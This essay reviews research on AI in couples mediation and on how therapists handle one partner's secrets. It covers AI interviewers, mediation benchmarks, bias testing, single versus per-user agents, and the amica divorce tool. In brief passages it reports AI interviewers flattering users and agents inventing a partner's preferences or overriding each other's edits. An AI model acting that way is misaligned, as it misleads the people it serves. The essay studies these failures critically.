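A more serious worry is that rewording can remove the complaint along with the insult. The app counts accusations as aggression, but an accusation such as "You hid $4,000 from me" may be true. A careful rewrite would keep the observation that Farid found the transfer on a bank statement in June, but it would probably drop "hid" because that is an inference. Helen could then respond to Farid's feelings without saying whether she hid the money. The feminist critics of neutrality would recognise this problem. I would want such a tool to remove "liar" and keep the question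 about the loan.

### Interviewing each side before they meet

Human mediators often talk to each party alone before the first joint meeting, a step called pre-mediation, but they also often skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversation with the parties beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. An AI could hold these conversations cheaply, and a human mediator could still run the joint meeting.

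The system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One interviews the person, starting with small talk and then covering their preferences, possible trade-offs, and how the other side might see things. Another estimates what the person wants and how they feel. A critic reviews each reply before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a summary for the human mediator.

Bergen and Kraus tested an AI interviewer on students who imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. The AI had no information about what the fictional roommates wanted. Twenty students talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. On five-point scales, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Confidence in a good outcome for everybody rose from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with the human. Neither kind of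 interview made students feel significantly readier to understand their roommates, although that is a large part of the interviews' purpose.

The AI was better than the human mediators at working out what students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 against their 0.95. But 36.6% of its messages contained some affirmation of the student, compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points on average, and as less important after talking to a human, by 0.36. The groups were small, but this is a bad sign, because somebody who cares more about every issue has less to trade.

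For a second study with 22 new students, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. They also made the critic stricter, and it rejected 22.2% of draft replies, up from 2.6%. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in their trust was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suggest that less affirmation may reduce rapport somewhat, though it's hard to tell with only 22 students.

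The paper describes the AI as "broadly comparable" to human mediators, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. The study tested whether each group improved but did not test whether the groups differed, and with about 20 students in each, it could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The students did not go on to negotiate, so the study shows that they felt better prepared, but not whether they would have reached a better agreement.

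If Helen and Farid each had such an interview, a human mediator would start with two summaries, and neither partner would have had to speak first in front of the other. The interviewer couldn't spot a trade that depends on knowing both sides, a limitation Bergen and Kraus accept because separate interviews can run at the same time. Somebody also has to decide what may pass from one interview to the other, which is a problem about secrets. The researchers' prompt told the model not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to admit this if asked, but a couple should be told at the start.

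### Commenting in a live exchange

A mediator that comments in a live chat has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. If it speaks too early, it may start the argument it meant to prevent, as Tomm did when he asked a contented couple about their problems. Two studies have tested models on this kind of task, but neither had real disputants read the models' comments.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, had a model write 1,661 conversations between characters from different countries who clash over a cultural value, such as Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore, who disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The researchers then asked six models to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six possible turns, and five of them usually stepped in too early.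 Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six worse. Training three of the smaller models on these conversations raised their accuracy above 91%. All six models are old, so their low scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. But the training result suggests that developers can teach models when to step in, at least in conversations built to one pattern.

To judge the mediators' comments, the researchers let the simulated characters carry on talking and had a model rate how far they had moved towards accepting the other culture. The software instructs the characters to start quarrelling at a set turn. If the mediator speaks before that turn, the instruction never comes and the characters go on chatting pleasantly. One model's badly timed comments therefore averaged 0.99 on a scale from −5 to 5, while its well-timed ones averaged 0.66. Lee and colleagues noticed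 this and compared only the well-timed comments, since including the others could easily have made a timing mistake look like successful mediation.

The ratings also agreed well with human judgement. But the researchers acknowledge that a character who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding conflict. Real people do this too, like Doherty's client who called himself selfish and then quit therapy.

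*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 737 hostile Reddit discussions. Each model assessed who was being unfair and where things had escalated, and wrote a message to calm people down. For each discussion, three large models proposed principles of good mediation, human annotators edited them, and another model used the edited principles to score the results out of 10.

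The twelve models' average scores all fell between 7.81 and 8.41, with a very small model scoring lowest and two of Anthropic's much more capable models scoring highest. Mediating a flame war might be so easy that capability hardly matters, but it seems more likely that the judge gave generous scores to anything that sounded like mediation.

Li and colleagues also had a small model play the Reddit users and reply to the mediator. The simulated users became less abusive but still disagreed about as much as before. The models' messages were longer and harder to read than messages people had written for other discussions, and they contained fewer questions. The lack of questions would matter for Helen and Farid, since couples therapists do much of their work by asking them.

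The two studies of live commentary mostly used models to grade text, while the SpeakSoftly and roommate studies asked people how things had gone for them. None of the four followed a couple long enough to find out whether they got along better.

### ChatGPT's answers compared with therapists'

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 18 short vignettes with those of 13 mental health professionals, nine of whom had a background in couples therapy. In a sample vignette, a partner who has been feeling low says that the other's advice to "snap out of it" makes them feel misunderstood. The professionals voted for the best human answer to each vignette, and members of the research team voted for ChatGPT's best answer. Then 830 people, chosen to resemble the US population, each read one of the two selected answers to every vignette. They guessed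 who had written it and rated it on five qualities, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it.

Participants in a study by Hatch and colleagues could barely tell therapists' answers from ChatGPT's, correctly identifying the therapists' 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time. They rated ChatGPT's answers higher, at an average of 27.7 on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 26.1 for the therapists'. The researchers call this a large effect, though the gap is 1.6 points out of a possible 30.

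ChatGPT's answers were nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the result. In a separate analysis, the researchers scored the answers with software and found that ChatGPT's sounded more empathic and connecting. Neither advantage was reliable once they controlled for length and the kinds of words used, though with only 36 answers, the estimates were imprecise.

People's guesses about who wrote an answer affected their ratings more than who actually wrote it. Answers they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. They may have marked down anything they thought came from a machine, or assumed that a good answer must have come from a person.

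Hatch and colleagues warn that a vignette is only a snapshot and may not generalise to actual therapy. One reason is that the people in a vignette don't respond. A live couple reacts to the therapist's first sentence, often badly, and much of her skill lies in what she does next. If she tells Farid that finding the transfer must have been a shock, Helen may roll her eyes, and the therapist then has to decide whether to stop and ask about it. A long, well-rounded paragraph may please someone reading the vignette, but in a live session Helen could leave the room before the therapist finishes it.

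The raters also had nothing at stake. A stranger can admire a reply that gently points out Farid's part in the problem, but Farid has to hear it in front of his wife. A single rating by an outsider can't show a split alliance, because detecting one requires both partners' opinions of the same therapist. The study does show that ChatGPT can write the kind of reply people expect from a couples therapist. A fairer test of skill would put the AI in a joint chat with real couples, ask both partners separately after each session whether they felt understood, and count how many couples came back.

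### Testing an AI for taking sides

If an AI concludes that Farid should apologise, the reason may be what Farid did. It may also be that Helen wrote first, that her name is more familiar, or that she uses full stops. An outsider can find out by keeping the facts of a dispute fixed and changing one thing at a time:

- **Names.** Farid becomes Frank, and everything else stays the same.
- **Genders.** The husband now lends the money and the wife finds the transfer.
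- **Speaking order.** Farid's account comes before Helen's, then after it.
- **Writing style.** Somebody rewrites Farid's angry fragments as tidy paragraphs and Helen's paragraphs as angry fragments, and checks that no facts have changed.

Each of these has two settings, so testing every combination takes 16 versions of each dispute. Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so each version needs several runs.

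In an invented example, an AI reads 100 disputes between partners A and B and says who has the stronger case. It favours A 62% of the time when A speaks first and 44% when A speaks second. The facts are the same in both orders, so the 18-point difference is an order effect. The average is 53%, roughly how often the AI favours A once speaking order is balanced. The remaining three-point lean towards A could be another bias, or A may have slightly better cases.

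We can't tell from the 18-point gap how many couples got a different verdict when the speaking order changed. It may be that 18 verdicts changed, all in favour of whoever spoke first. But 94 could have changed, with 56 going to A only when A spoke first and 38 going to A only when A spoke second. The order effect would still be 18 points, but the AI would be close to useless as a judge. A tester should therefore report the number of changed verdicts as well as the gap.

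Some of the gap between the two percentages could also be due to chance. If they came from separate sets of 100 disputes, the margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points either way. With 1,000 disputes in each set, it would be about four.

Verdicts are also a crude measure of bias, because a decent mediator seldom gives them. Testers would learn more by counting how often the AI asks each person the harder questions, asks them to apologise and includes their proposal in the draft agreement. Swapping the two people's genders can also change the situation being described. "He stood in the doorway" and "she stood in the doorway" may describe different degrees of danger, so responding to them differently isn't automatically bias. Testers have to decide beforehand which differences would be justified.

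The both-sides test by Cheng and colleagues is similar, but it doesn't hold the facts fixed. Lee and colleagues found that their models favoured early points in a conversation when choosing when to step in, but this doesn't show whom the models would side with.

An order effect is fairly easy to correct when the AI reads two written statements, because the developer can run the model on both orders and keep only the conclusions it reaches both times. In a live chat, somebody has to write first. In Helen and Farid's marriage that may usually be the same person, so the effect could consistently favor one of them.

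### One shared assistant or one each

Helen and Farid could also each have an assistant of their own and let the two assistants work things out. The best evidence on this comes from outside couples research. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single AI agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows three of them, with results for Claude Opus 5:

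| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | A limited computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software team | A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

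In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as paying extra so the others could pay less. Across all the scenarios, the single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams.

Some of the teams' failures were mundane. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but had it in view at the time of ordering in only 47–67%. Agents also overrode each other's edits in roughly two thirds to three quarters of these episodes. According to a model that judged the transcripts, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the episodes with Claude models. For example, Helen's assistant might tell Farid's that she is "fine with either" when she hasn't said so.

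Better rules helped a good deal. When the researchers reran failed episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, against 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. That comparison may favour the teams, since the researchers wrote the instructions to fix the teams' mistakes, but it shows that separate agents needn't do worse than a single one.

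It's unclear how much of this applies to a couple. Paliskara and colleagues tested teams ranging from four users to dozens, but not pairs. Their users made a request and then left it to the agents, and they had no marriage to go back to afterwards. Most of the settings also had a known best outcome. In the research group, for example, every job had a value on one common scale, but there is no such scale for Helen's and Farid's wishes.

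The study is more useful for the chores that couples delegate. Two assistants booking a holiday or drawing up a budget could well commit to a plan before reading each other's messages, or invent a preference for the absent partner, so one shared assistant looks safer for those jobs. The results are very little help in deciding which arrangement would help Helen and Farid understand each other.

There is a good case for separate advocates when the partners want incompatible things. If Farid is planning to leave and Helen is trying to keep him, neither a shared assistant nor a couples therapist can fully support both. With her own assistant, Helen could also think aloud before deciding what to tell Farid. A partner who argues badly or gives in quickly would have help preparing, which might reduce the other's advantage. Both partners would know whose side each assistant was on, whereas a shared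 assistant with an 18-point order effect would look neutral to them. Divorcing couples often hire two lawyers for similar reasons.

But each advocate gets only one side of the story, and current models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Helen and Farid could each come back with a well-written case and less willingness to apologise. The partner with the more expensive subscription might also have the better advocate. A couple who hope to stay together could prepare with their own assistants, instructed to challenge them as in the second roommate study, and then decide things in a joint chat. Once a couple are dividing the savings, the argument for giving each partner an advocate is much stronger.

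### A tool that proposes terms

Separating couples in Australia have been able to use an online tool called amica since June 2020. National Legal Aid and the Legal Services Commission of South Australia created it with federal funding, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *amica* page. amica's *A smart and simple way to separate* sets out the steps. One partner answers a checklist to see whether the tool is suitable, signs up and invites the other. Each enters information about their relationship, property and any children. They then work through the arrangements together, and amica turns whatever they agree on into a document they can download.

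For property, the tool uses AI to suggest a percentage split based on the length of the relationship, each person's age, health and earnings, what each contributed (including childcare) and what each will need in future. In a sample screen from amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property*, the user would receive 45%, or $450,000, and a former partner called Sam would receive 55%. The user can accept the suggestion and send it to Sam, or change it and explain why. According to the site, "you both get a say at each step in the process".

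Amica is meant to give each partner a say, a veto and an estimate of what a court would probably consider fair. The estimate makes it quite different from a mediator who helps a couple reach whatever terms they freely choose. The estimate could protect Helen if she were about to accept 30% out of guilt over the loan, because she would see that lawyers would expect her to get more. It could also make a good private arrangement look like a mistake.

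Jake Bonnici of the Legal Services Commission told AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* that the tool is for couples who are still on speaking terms, and that its estimate depends on the information they supply. If Farid leaves out an account, the percentages will look certain but be wrong. The Lawyer Mag's *Online tool helps thousands of amicably separating couples, Australian attorney-general shares* reports that the government also says the tool doesn't suit cases involving family violence. The same article says the tool reflects 1,300 family law scenarios based on court cases and was tested by legal aid lawyers. Couples can first see a proposed division for free. A parenting or property agreement then costs $297 and draft court orders for property cost $990, with reductions for some people on low incomes.

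Published figures on amica mostly measure how much it is used. In *Low-cost online tool ‘amica’ assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, says the tool has supported more than 17,000 separations. Public Sector Network's *Increasing Access to Equitable Justice with Amica, South Australia’s Government Platform*, a case study with the operator's chief operating officer, reports 9,000 registered cases and 1,400 finalised agreements. About 16% of registered cases had ended in a finalised agreement, though some of the other couples were presumably still negotiating, and some may have settled elsewhere. These figures don't show whether the agreements were fair or lasted, or whether both partners understood what they were giving up.

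A related version called amica one also shows a suggested division to one partner, who can then invite the other to use amica. Farid could arrive with a percentage in mind that the tool had calculated from his facts alone, and Helen would have to persuade him to accept less. An evaluator could test the suggestions by entering the same couple twice, once with Farid as the first user and once with Helen, and checking whether the percentages stay the same.

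## Secrets told by one partner

Anyone who talks to two people separately has to decide what to pass on. Couples therapists have argued about this mostly over affairs, and Goldman's *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Couples Therapy* gives trainees a typical case. Alex and Jordan, a married couple, have had four sessions and want to rebuild trust. Between sessions, Alex emails the therapist that he is having an affair and begs her not to tell Jordan because "It would destroy him." Jordan increasingly suspects that Alex is hiding something and asks the therapist whether Alex has told her anything privately.

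If the therapist says no, she is lying. If she says "I can't tell you", Jordan will probably guess that the answer is yes, unless he knows she would have said the same if Alex had never written. How she can decently answer depends on what she told the couple before the email arrived.

### What the therapist can answer

*Treating Infidelity* (Snyder and Doss, 2005) lists four policies from the psychologist Michael Gottlieb. A therapist can keep everything one partner tells her in private confidential, or nothing. She can also agree to keep certain things confidential as a matter of personal privacy, or to keep something confidential for a while on the understanding that it will be disclosed later. Kuo's 2009 article *Secrets or No Secrets* presents a starker choice, but in practice many therapists keep some secrets but not others.

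Suppose Alex and Jordan's therapist promised to keep every confidence. She may urge Alex to confess his affair and help him prepare, but she must not tell Jordan about it or hint at it. Schneider and Levinson (2005), in *Ethical Dilemmas Related to Disclosure Issues*, think that if Jordan voices a suspicion, the therapist may be able to do little more than ask, "What makes you think that?" They call this position extremely uncomfortable, if not untenable. The question is also a bit misleading, because it invites Jordan to examine a suspicion the therapist knows is correct. The next joint session may be worse. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes one in which a client asks why they couldn't reach their partner last Wednesday evening, and everyone else in the room knows the answer.

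Once Jordan's therapist knows his partner's secret, she can't go back to not knowing it. Schneider and Levinson describe the effort of checking, with every sentence, where a piece of information came from and whether she is allowed to use it. If Jordan later learns the secret, he will also learn that his therapist knew, and she may never be able to help him again.

Under a no-secrets policy, both partners have agreed that the therapist may share what either says alone. She would normally go back to Alex first, tell him she won't keep this from Jordan, and offer to help him say it himself at the next session. She could tell Jordan, "Alex has written to me about something the two of you need to discuss, and we'll do that on Thursday." This is honest, but Jordan will have a miserable few days. Psychotherapy Networker asked several therapists about a client called Mark, who had a secret concerning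 an old girlfriend. One of them, Katherine Knott, would also tell him that she can't keep the secret and explain why. She would then see him alone to work on the selfishness and impulsivity that she thinks are damaging his relationship.

The risk here is telling Jordan too early or badly. Nobody can take the news back, and if the therapist tells him, Alex loses the chance to tell him first.

Under a policy of announced discretion, the therapist says at the start that she will decide case by case whether to keep a secret. One practice's page, *Confidentiality in couples therapy*, offers a test: "Does this secret compromise the couple's goal for therapy?" Alex's affair clearly does, since he and Jordan came to rebuild trust. Snyder and Doss describe how she might then keep the affair confidential for a fixed period, offer Alex individual sessions to prepare for telling Jordan, and stop the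 couples therapy if he still refuses. Until that period ends, though, she has to answer Jordan's question as a therapist who keeps every confidence would.

### Permission has to come first

Standard 2.2 of the 2026 AAMFT code forbids a therapist to reveal one person's confidences to others in the client unit without that person's prior written permission. So although Jordan and Alex share a therapist, she can't tell Jordan what Alex told her in private unless Alex first agrees in writing.

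Under a no-secrets policy, the therapist gets this permission before there is anything to reveal. Both partners sign a form at the outset, so when the email arrives, the therapist already has Alex's consent to discuss it with Jordan. CAMFT, the California association, tells its members that under such an agreement, passing information from one partner to the other isn't a breach of confidentiality, and it provides a sample agreement on its website. The counselling clinic at the University of Houston-Clear Lake tells clients in its form that it can't promise to protect one partner's secrets from the other, and applies this to all individual contact with the therapist. The therapist may still hold back disclosures about physical safety, such as domestic violence.

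If Alex never gave the written permission that the standard requires, an AAMFT member can't tell Jordan about the affair, however strongly she believes he should know. Announcing the policy aloud in the first session isn't enough. She can ask Alex to sign now, but he has just begged her to keep quiet. Otherwise she can try to persuade him to tell Jordan himself, or stop treating the couple without saying why.

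The textbook chapter *9.2 Ethical Considerations* suggests that if the couple had known from the start that the counsellor regards the relationship as her client, it would be clear that she might not be able to keep one partner's affair from the other. That may be clear to the counsellor, but "the relationship is my client" describes her duties, and a partner could hear it many times without realising that it was meant to let her repeat what he says on the phone. Under standard 2.2, hearing it wouldn't count as agreeing to that.

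The same gap can arise when the format of therapy changes. Suppose Alex had seen the therapist alone for six months, told her about the affair under the rules of individual therapy, and then brought Jordan along. Snyder and Doss report that many therapists won't switch to couples therapy after more than a few individual sessions. Some refer the couple to a colleague. Others agree to switch if they can first see the second partner alone and the first partner agrees to disclose the affair within the first few joint sessions. It is fair to apply a new form to what Alex said in those six months only if the form explicitly covers it and Alex understands that.

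Advance permission also has a weakness, because partners sign the form in the first session and may change their minds before they disclose a secret. Alex, for example, might add a line to his email withdrawing his consent. The therapist could insist that he is bound by what he signed, but it would be more sensible for the form to address this beforehand. It could say, for instance, that either partner may withdraw permission for future disclosures and that the couples therapy then ends. Snyder and Doss warn that even people who have explicitly accepted the limits often find creative ways to tell the therapist about an affair and then demand that she keep it secret.

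### Privacy and secrecy

Few therapists want to pass on to one partner everything the other says. Crespo, in *Common Issues in Couples Therapy*, written for an ethics committee of psychologists in Los Angeles, notes that couples' secrets are often benign. But a current affair makes it hard for the therapist to stay neutral.

The family therapist Mark Karpel gave the classic account of this difference in *Family Process* in 1980. On his view, whether something is private or secret depends largely on how relevant it is to the person who doesn't know. If Helen finds Farid's mother tiring, she can keep that to herself. Her second loan to her brother is a secret, because half the money is Farid's and he is making plans as if it were still there. Karpel recommended "accountability with discretion", which asks a therapist to take the unaware person's interests seriously without assuming she must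 disclose every fact.

Some secrets are more relevant than others, though. Snyder and Doss give three cases in which therapists might reasonably decide differently. In the first, a partner had a brief affair ten years ago with someone the other partner doesn't know. In the second, an equally brief affair happened two months ago, during a two-week trial separation, with the other partner's friend. In the third, a partner has recently begun an affair and isn't sure whether to end it or whether to mention it. Schneider and Levinson suggest questions that help place a case on this scale, such as whether the affair is over, whether the two are still in contact, what lies covered it up, and how comfortable the client is with continuing to hide it.

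The harder question is who decides whether a secret is relevant. Alex will say that the affair is nobody's business because it's nearly over. Jordan might say that even the affair from ten years ago matters, because he would have made different choices since then if he had known. For Snyder and Doss, one of the most difficult situations is when a partner has made "no affairs" a condition of staying married. The therapist may think a past affair is trivial, but Jordan has already said that it matters to him.

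### Whether an affair should come out

Butler, Harper and Seedall (2009), in *Facilitated Disclosure versus Clinical Accommodation of Infidelity Secrets*, argue from relationship ethics and attachment theory that helping the unfaithful partner disclose voluntarily is the most ethical course and gives the couple the best prospect of becoming close again. They understand why a therapist might go along with the secret, since couples are distressed and volatile after an affair comes out, and silence can seem efficient and kind. In a 2010 article based on a survey of therapists, Butler and three other colleagues treated the problem as a conflict between the confidentiality a therapist owes each partner and the equal advocacy she owes them both.

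Butler and colleagues want disclosure to be voluntary, so the therapist helps Alex tell Jordan the secret instead of revealing it herself. This also fits standard 2.2, because a therapist doesn't need anyone's written permission to help Alex speak.

The argument from honesty is strong while the affair continues. Jordan is paying for a treatment, and placing his hopes in it, when it can't do what he thinks it is doing. If he asks for more affection and Alex is saving his for somebody else, the therapist will be coaching Jordan on a problem whose cause he doesn't know, and it would be strange to call that couples therapy.

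The case for disclosure is weaker when the affair is over. The psychologist Shirley Glass thought it inappropriate to treat a couple together while the therapist shared a secret alliance with the unfaithful spouse. But according to Schneider and Levinson, she was willing to see the couple without bringing up the affair if it had ended first. Schneider and Levinson themselves favour disclosure with few exceptions, which might include a risk of violence, a spouse too ill to cope with the news, and behaviour from long ago that the client has worked through and that never affected the present relationship. They also warn that their clients, who have sexual addictions, will use almost any excuse not to tell.

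Limited evidence links disclosure to better results. In *Infidelity and behavioral couple therapy*, Atkins, Eldridge and colleagues (2005) studied 19 couples with an affair among the 134 in a randomised trial of marital therapy. These couples began therapy more distressed than the others, but those who revealed the affair before or during therapy improved more in satisfaction than couples with no affair. Snyder and Doss report that couples in which an affair stayed secret during treatment did worse than couples in which one was revealed.

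Popular articles have turned such results into alarming percentages. Choosing Therapy, a counselling website, says that only 20% of couples are still married after five years if the affair stayed secret, compared with 57% if it came out. The figures seem to come from a 2014 follow-up that tracked 19 couples for five years, according to Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *What percentage of marriages survive infidelity?*. With 19 couples, both percentages are possible only if one of five couples with a secret affair stayed married and eight of 14 with a revealed affair did. If secrecy made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five.

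The trial randomised couples to different kinds of therapy but let them decide whether to disclose an affair. Somebody who confesses has often decided to give up the affair and try to save the marriage, and that decision could explain the better outcome even if the confession itself had no effect.

Schneider and Levinson cite a more hopeful finding from people in recovery from sexual addiction and their partners. More than 60% of the addicts and over 80% of the partners felt at the time that disclosure was the right thing to do. After longer in recovery, 96% of the addicts and 93% of the partners thought so. Most of the partners had threatened to leave when they heard. These people had stayed with a recovery programme, so the sample probably misses many for whom disclosure was a disaster. The partners also reported that it was very hard to trust again when they learned the truth a piece at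 a time. So if Alex does tell Jordan, he should give the broad outline of everything at once.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned couples to therapists with different policies on secrets. Snyder and Doss called for such studies in 2005. For *A Scoping Review of the Practice Recommendations of Secrets in Couple’s Therapy*, Mark and Schuman (2020) searched for articles on how therapists should handle secrets and found seven. They conclude that the evidence favours letting therapists use their professional judgement, together with a clear written policy that the clients sign. This advice seems reasonable, but seven articles can't show which policy helps more couples.

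### Why Caldwell gave up his no-secrets policy

According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Foreign Affairs*, the conventional wisdom among family therapists was once to avoid learning about secrets such as affairs, so as not to end up in a triangle with one partner against the other. No-secrets policies partly share this aim. They stop one partner from recruiting the therapist as an ally, and they spare the other partner the discovery that both their partner and their therapist had been keeping the same secret from them.

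Ben Caldwell, a Californian couples therapist who has served on the AAMFT Ethics Committee, started out with a no-secrets policy. Caldwell (2024) writes in *How keeping secrets can help couples therapy succeed* that he wanted clients to see that the relationship was his client. He also worried that if he kept confidences for many couples, he would forget which facts were secret and reveal one by accident. But his clients still had secrets, and under the policy they hid them from him too. Very few told him about violence, although he knew from research that it is common among couples. When affairs came out, he was as surprised as the other partner.

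His clients now agree that he has "the right but not the obligation" to share what they tell him individually. He says couples immediately became more honest during assessment. He heard early about affairs, substance abuse and violent arguments, often from people who desperately wanted their partner to know but didn't want to destroy the relationship. He could then work with them on when and how to tell their partner. He also believes his treatment became more successful and clients respected him more.

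He admits that this approach sometimes requires him to pretend not to know something, and that on rare occasions he has revealed a secret before the person was ready.

The wording changed surprisingly little. The old policy already gave Caldwell the right, but not the obligation, to bring up in joint sessions anything a partner had told him alone, and both versions would permit him to tell Jordan about the affair. The policies differed in what they led clients to expect. People who sign something called a no-secrets policy presumably assume that their partner will hear everything, while people who are asked to trust the therapist's judgement hope that some things will stay private. If that is right, a therapist could get much of the benefit Caldwell saw by explaining more carefully what she does with what each partner tells her alone.

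It could also mean that his clients were taking a bigger risk than they realised. Somebody who confides in him feels safer but has the same legal protection as before.

His account is one therapist's impression, without a comparison group, and he had presumably become more experienced by the time he switched. But it fits what other therapists say. At a workshop that Schneider and Levinson draw on, a counsellor described how legal depositions after couples divorced had revealed important facts about a client that would have changed the counselling. The therapist most needs to hear from clients who fear their partner, and they have the most reason to keep quiet under a no-secrets policy.

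### What mediators, discernment counsellors and lawyers do

Mediators also work with two people at once, but their default is the opposite of a no-secrets policy. A mediator often meets one party in a private session called a caucus. The 2005 *Model Standards* forbid her to convey what she learns there to anyone else, directly or indirectly, unless the person who told her consents.

This suits bargaining. Suppose Farid tells the mediator alone that he wants 60% of the savings but would settle for 45%. If she had to tell Helen, Helen would offer 45%, so Farid would do better not to mention it. Because he can speak freely, the mediator may notice that a deal is possible and keep them talking. Helen isn't deceived as Jordan is, because she knows that Farid has a lowest figure, as she does, and that he won't volunteer it. But if Farid hid a bank account, Helen would be deceived about the sum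 she was agreeing to divide, and a mediator who knew about the account would normally have to stop if he refused to disclose it.

Discernment counselling, which Doherty developed for undecided couples, also depends on separate conversations. It lasts up to five sessions, and the counsellor spends most of each one talking with one partner at a time. Each partner then tells the other, with the counsellor present, some of what they have learned about themselves. The counsellor doesn't carry messages between them.

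A partner who is thinking of leaving needs somewhere to say so, and perhaps to say that there is somebody else. Discernment counselling can allow this because its purpose is to help two people decide whether to try to repair the marriage. An affair that would wreck couples therapy may be just what one of them needs to consider in making that decision. The secret can't be kept indefinitely, though. If Alex and Jordan went on to couples therapy, Alex would need to deal with the affair, and the therapist would again face the problem in Goldman's case. Goldman lists affairs and differing agendas among the situations in which couples therapy may be unsuitable, so a few sessions of discernment counselling might have been a better place for this couple to start.

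Lawyers who represent both spouses are closer to a no-secrets policy. In *A. v. B.*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1999, a law firm had drawn up wills for a husband and wife, each leaving property to the other. Another woman then hired the same firm to bring a paternity claim against the husband, and the firm missed the conflict because of a clerical error in his name. When it found out, it dropped the paternity case and told the husband that it planned to tell his wife he had a child outside the marriage, without identifying the child or the mother. The husband went to court to stop the disclosure and lost.

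The child mattered because, under the wills, the wife's property could go to her husband if she died first, and later from him to a child she had never heard of. The court held that by staying silent the husband had in effect used the firm's services to defraud her, and New Jersey's rules for lawyers permitted the firm to reveal enough to correct this. It helped the firm that it had heard about the child from the child's mother and not from the husband in confidence. The couple had signed a letter saying that information from one of them might become available to the other, but it didn't expressly authorise the firm to disclose confidences. The court advised lawyers to agree explicitly with joint clients, at the start, on what they will share.

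Alex and Jordan's situation looks more like the wills case than a mediation. Jordan is relying on a professional he shares with Alex rather than bargaining with Alex, and he hasn't accepted that Alex will hold things back. Alex's secret defeats the purpose they both agreed to. This is a good argument for a no-secrets policy on affairs. The comparison fails in one respect. The lawyers could finish the wills even if the husband never confided in them again, but both the therapist and Jordan need Alex to keep talking.

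### What any policy needs

Snyder and Doss find it repeated throughout the literature that a therapist is in the worst position if she never announced a policy on secrets. Goldman recommends that clients consent to the policy before they meet the therapist, preferably in the paperwork. The policy should also cover emails, phone calls and brief conversations in the corridor while the other partner is away, since people tend to confess in these settings.

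Both partners have to understand how the therapist will handle secrets, and a signature doesn't prove that they do. The practice behind *Confidentiality in couples therapy* describes a possible dilemma to the couple before it sees them separately. A therapist could also ask each partner, "If your partner told me about an affair tomorrow, what do you think I would do?" If they give different answers, she hasn't explained her policy properly.

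The therapist must apply the same policy to both partners. This is easy if the rule is to keep every secret or none, and harder if the therapist uses discretion. A therapist who keeps Helen's second loan secret because she is ashamed of it, but tells her about Farid's undeclared bonus because he seems smug, is applying a different policy to each. Unequal contact is also a problem, because the partner who calls more often has more chances to confide. Goldman suggests using group emails and texts wherever possible. A developer who wrote a secrets policy into software would face the same conditions, with the added difficulty that users click through notices without reading them.

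Finally, the therapist needs a way to end the therapy without revealing the secret. Snyder and Doss suggest requiring Alex to tell Jordan that he has decided to end it. If Alex refuses, the therapist can say in a joint session, without giving her reasons, that she has concluded he isn't committed enough for the therapy to work, and decline to continue. But Jordan asked her last week whether Alex was hiding something, so he can infer from this that Alex was.

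Ending therapy without explanation protects a secret only if the therapist also does it for other reasons. Suppose she sees 100 couples, and in ten of them one partner confides an affair and refuses to tell the other. If she ends therapy without explanation only with those ten, every unexplained ending reveals an affair. If she also does it with ten of the other 90, because she is the wrong therapist for them or therapy isn't helping, half of the unexplained endings still involve a confided affair, so the other partner would be right to worry. She can protect the secret a little better by telling every couple at the start that she sometimes stops without giving reasons, and by offering each partner the name of another therapist when she does.

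## Shared accounts, private chats and AI memory

A therapist who has read Alex's email about his affair still knows about it when she meets with Jordan. An AI can avoid this problem because the model behind a chatbot doesn't normally change as people talk to it. Products that seem to remember their users store text outside the model, such as old chats and short notes about the person, and add whatever looks relevant to the model's input before it replies. If that input contains nothing from Alex when Jordan asks a question, the model can't reveal what he wrote. Whether an AI keeps a secret therefore depends first on which stored text the product adds to each conversation, and how the model handles the secret matters only if that text includes it.

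### Where one message can go

Suppose Helen types, "How do I tell Farid about the second loan?" What happens to her message depends on how the couple have set up the AI.

| Set-up | Who can read it | What the model can recall when Farid writes | What the partners would reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One login for both | Helen and Farid | Her messages and his, as if from one user | Helen expects some privacy, Farid expects access |
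| Two private chats with separate memories | Helen | Only what Farid has written or connected | Neither partner's chats reach the other |
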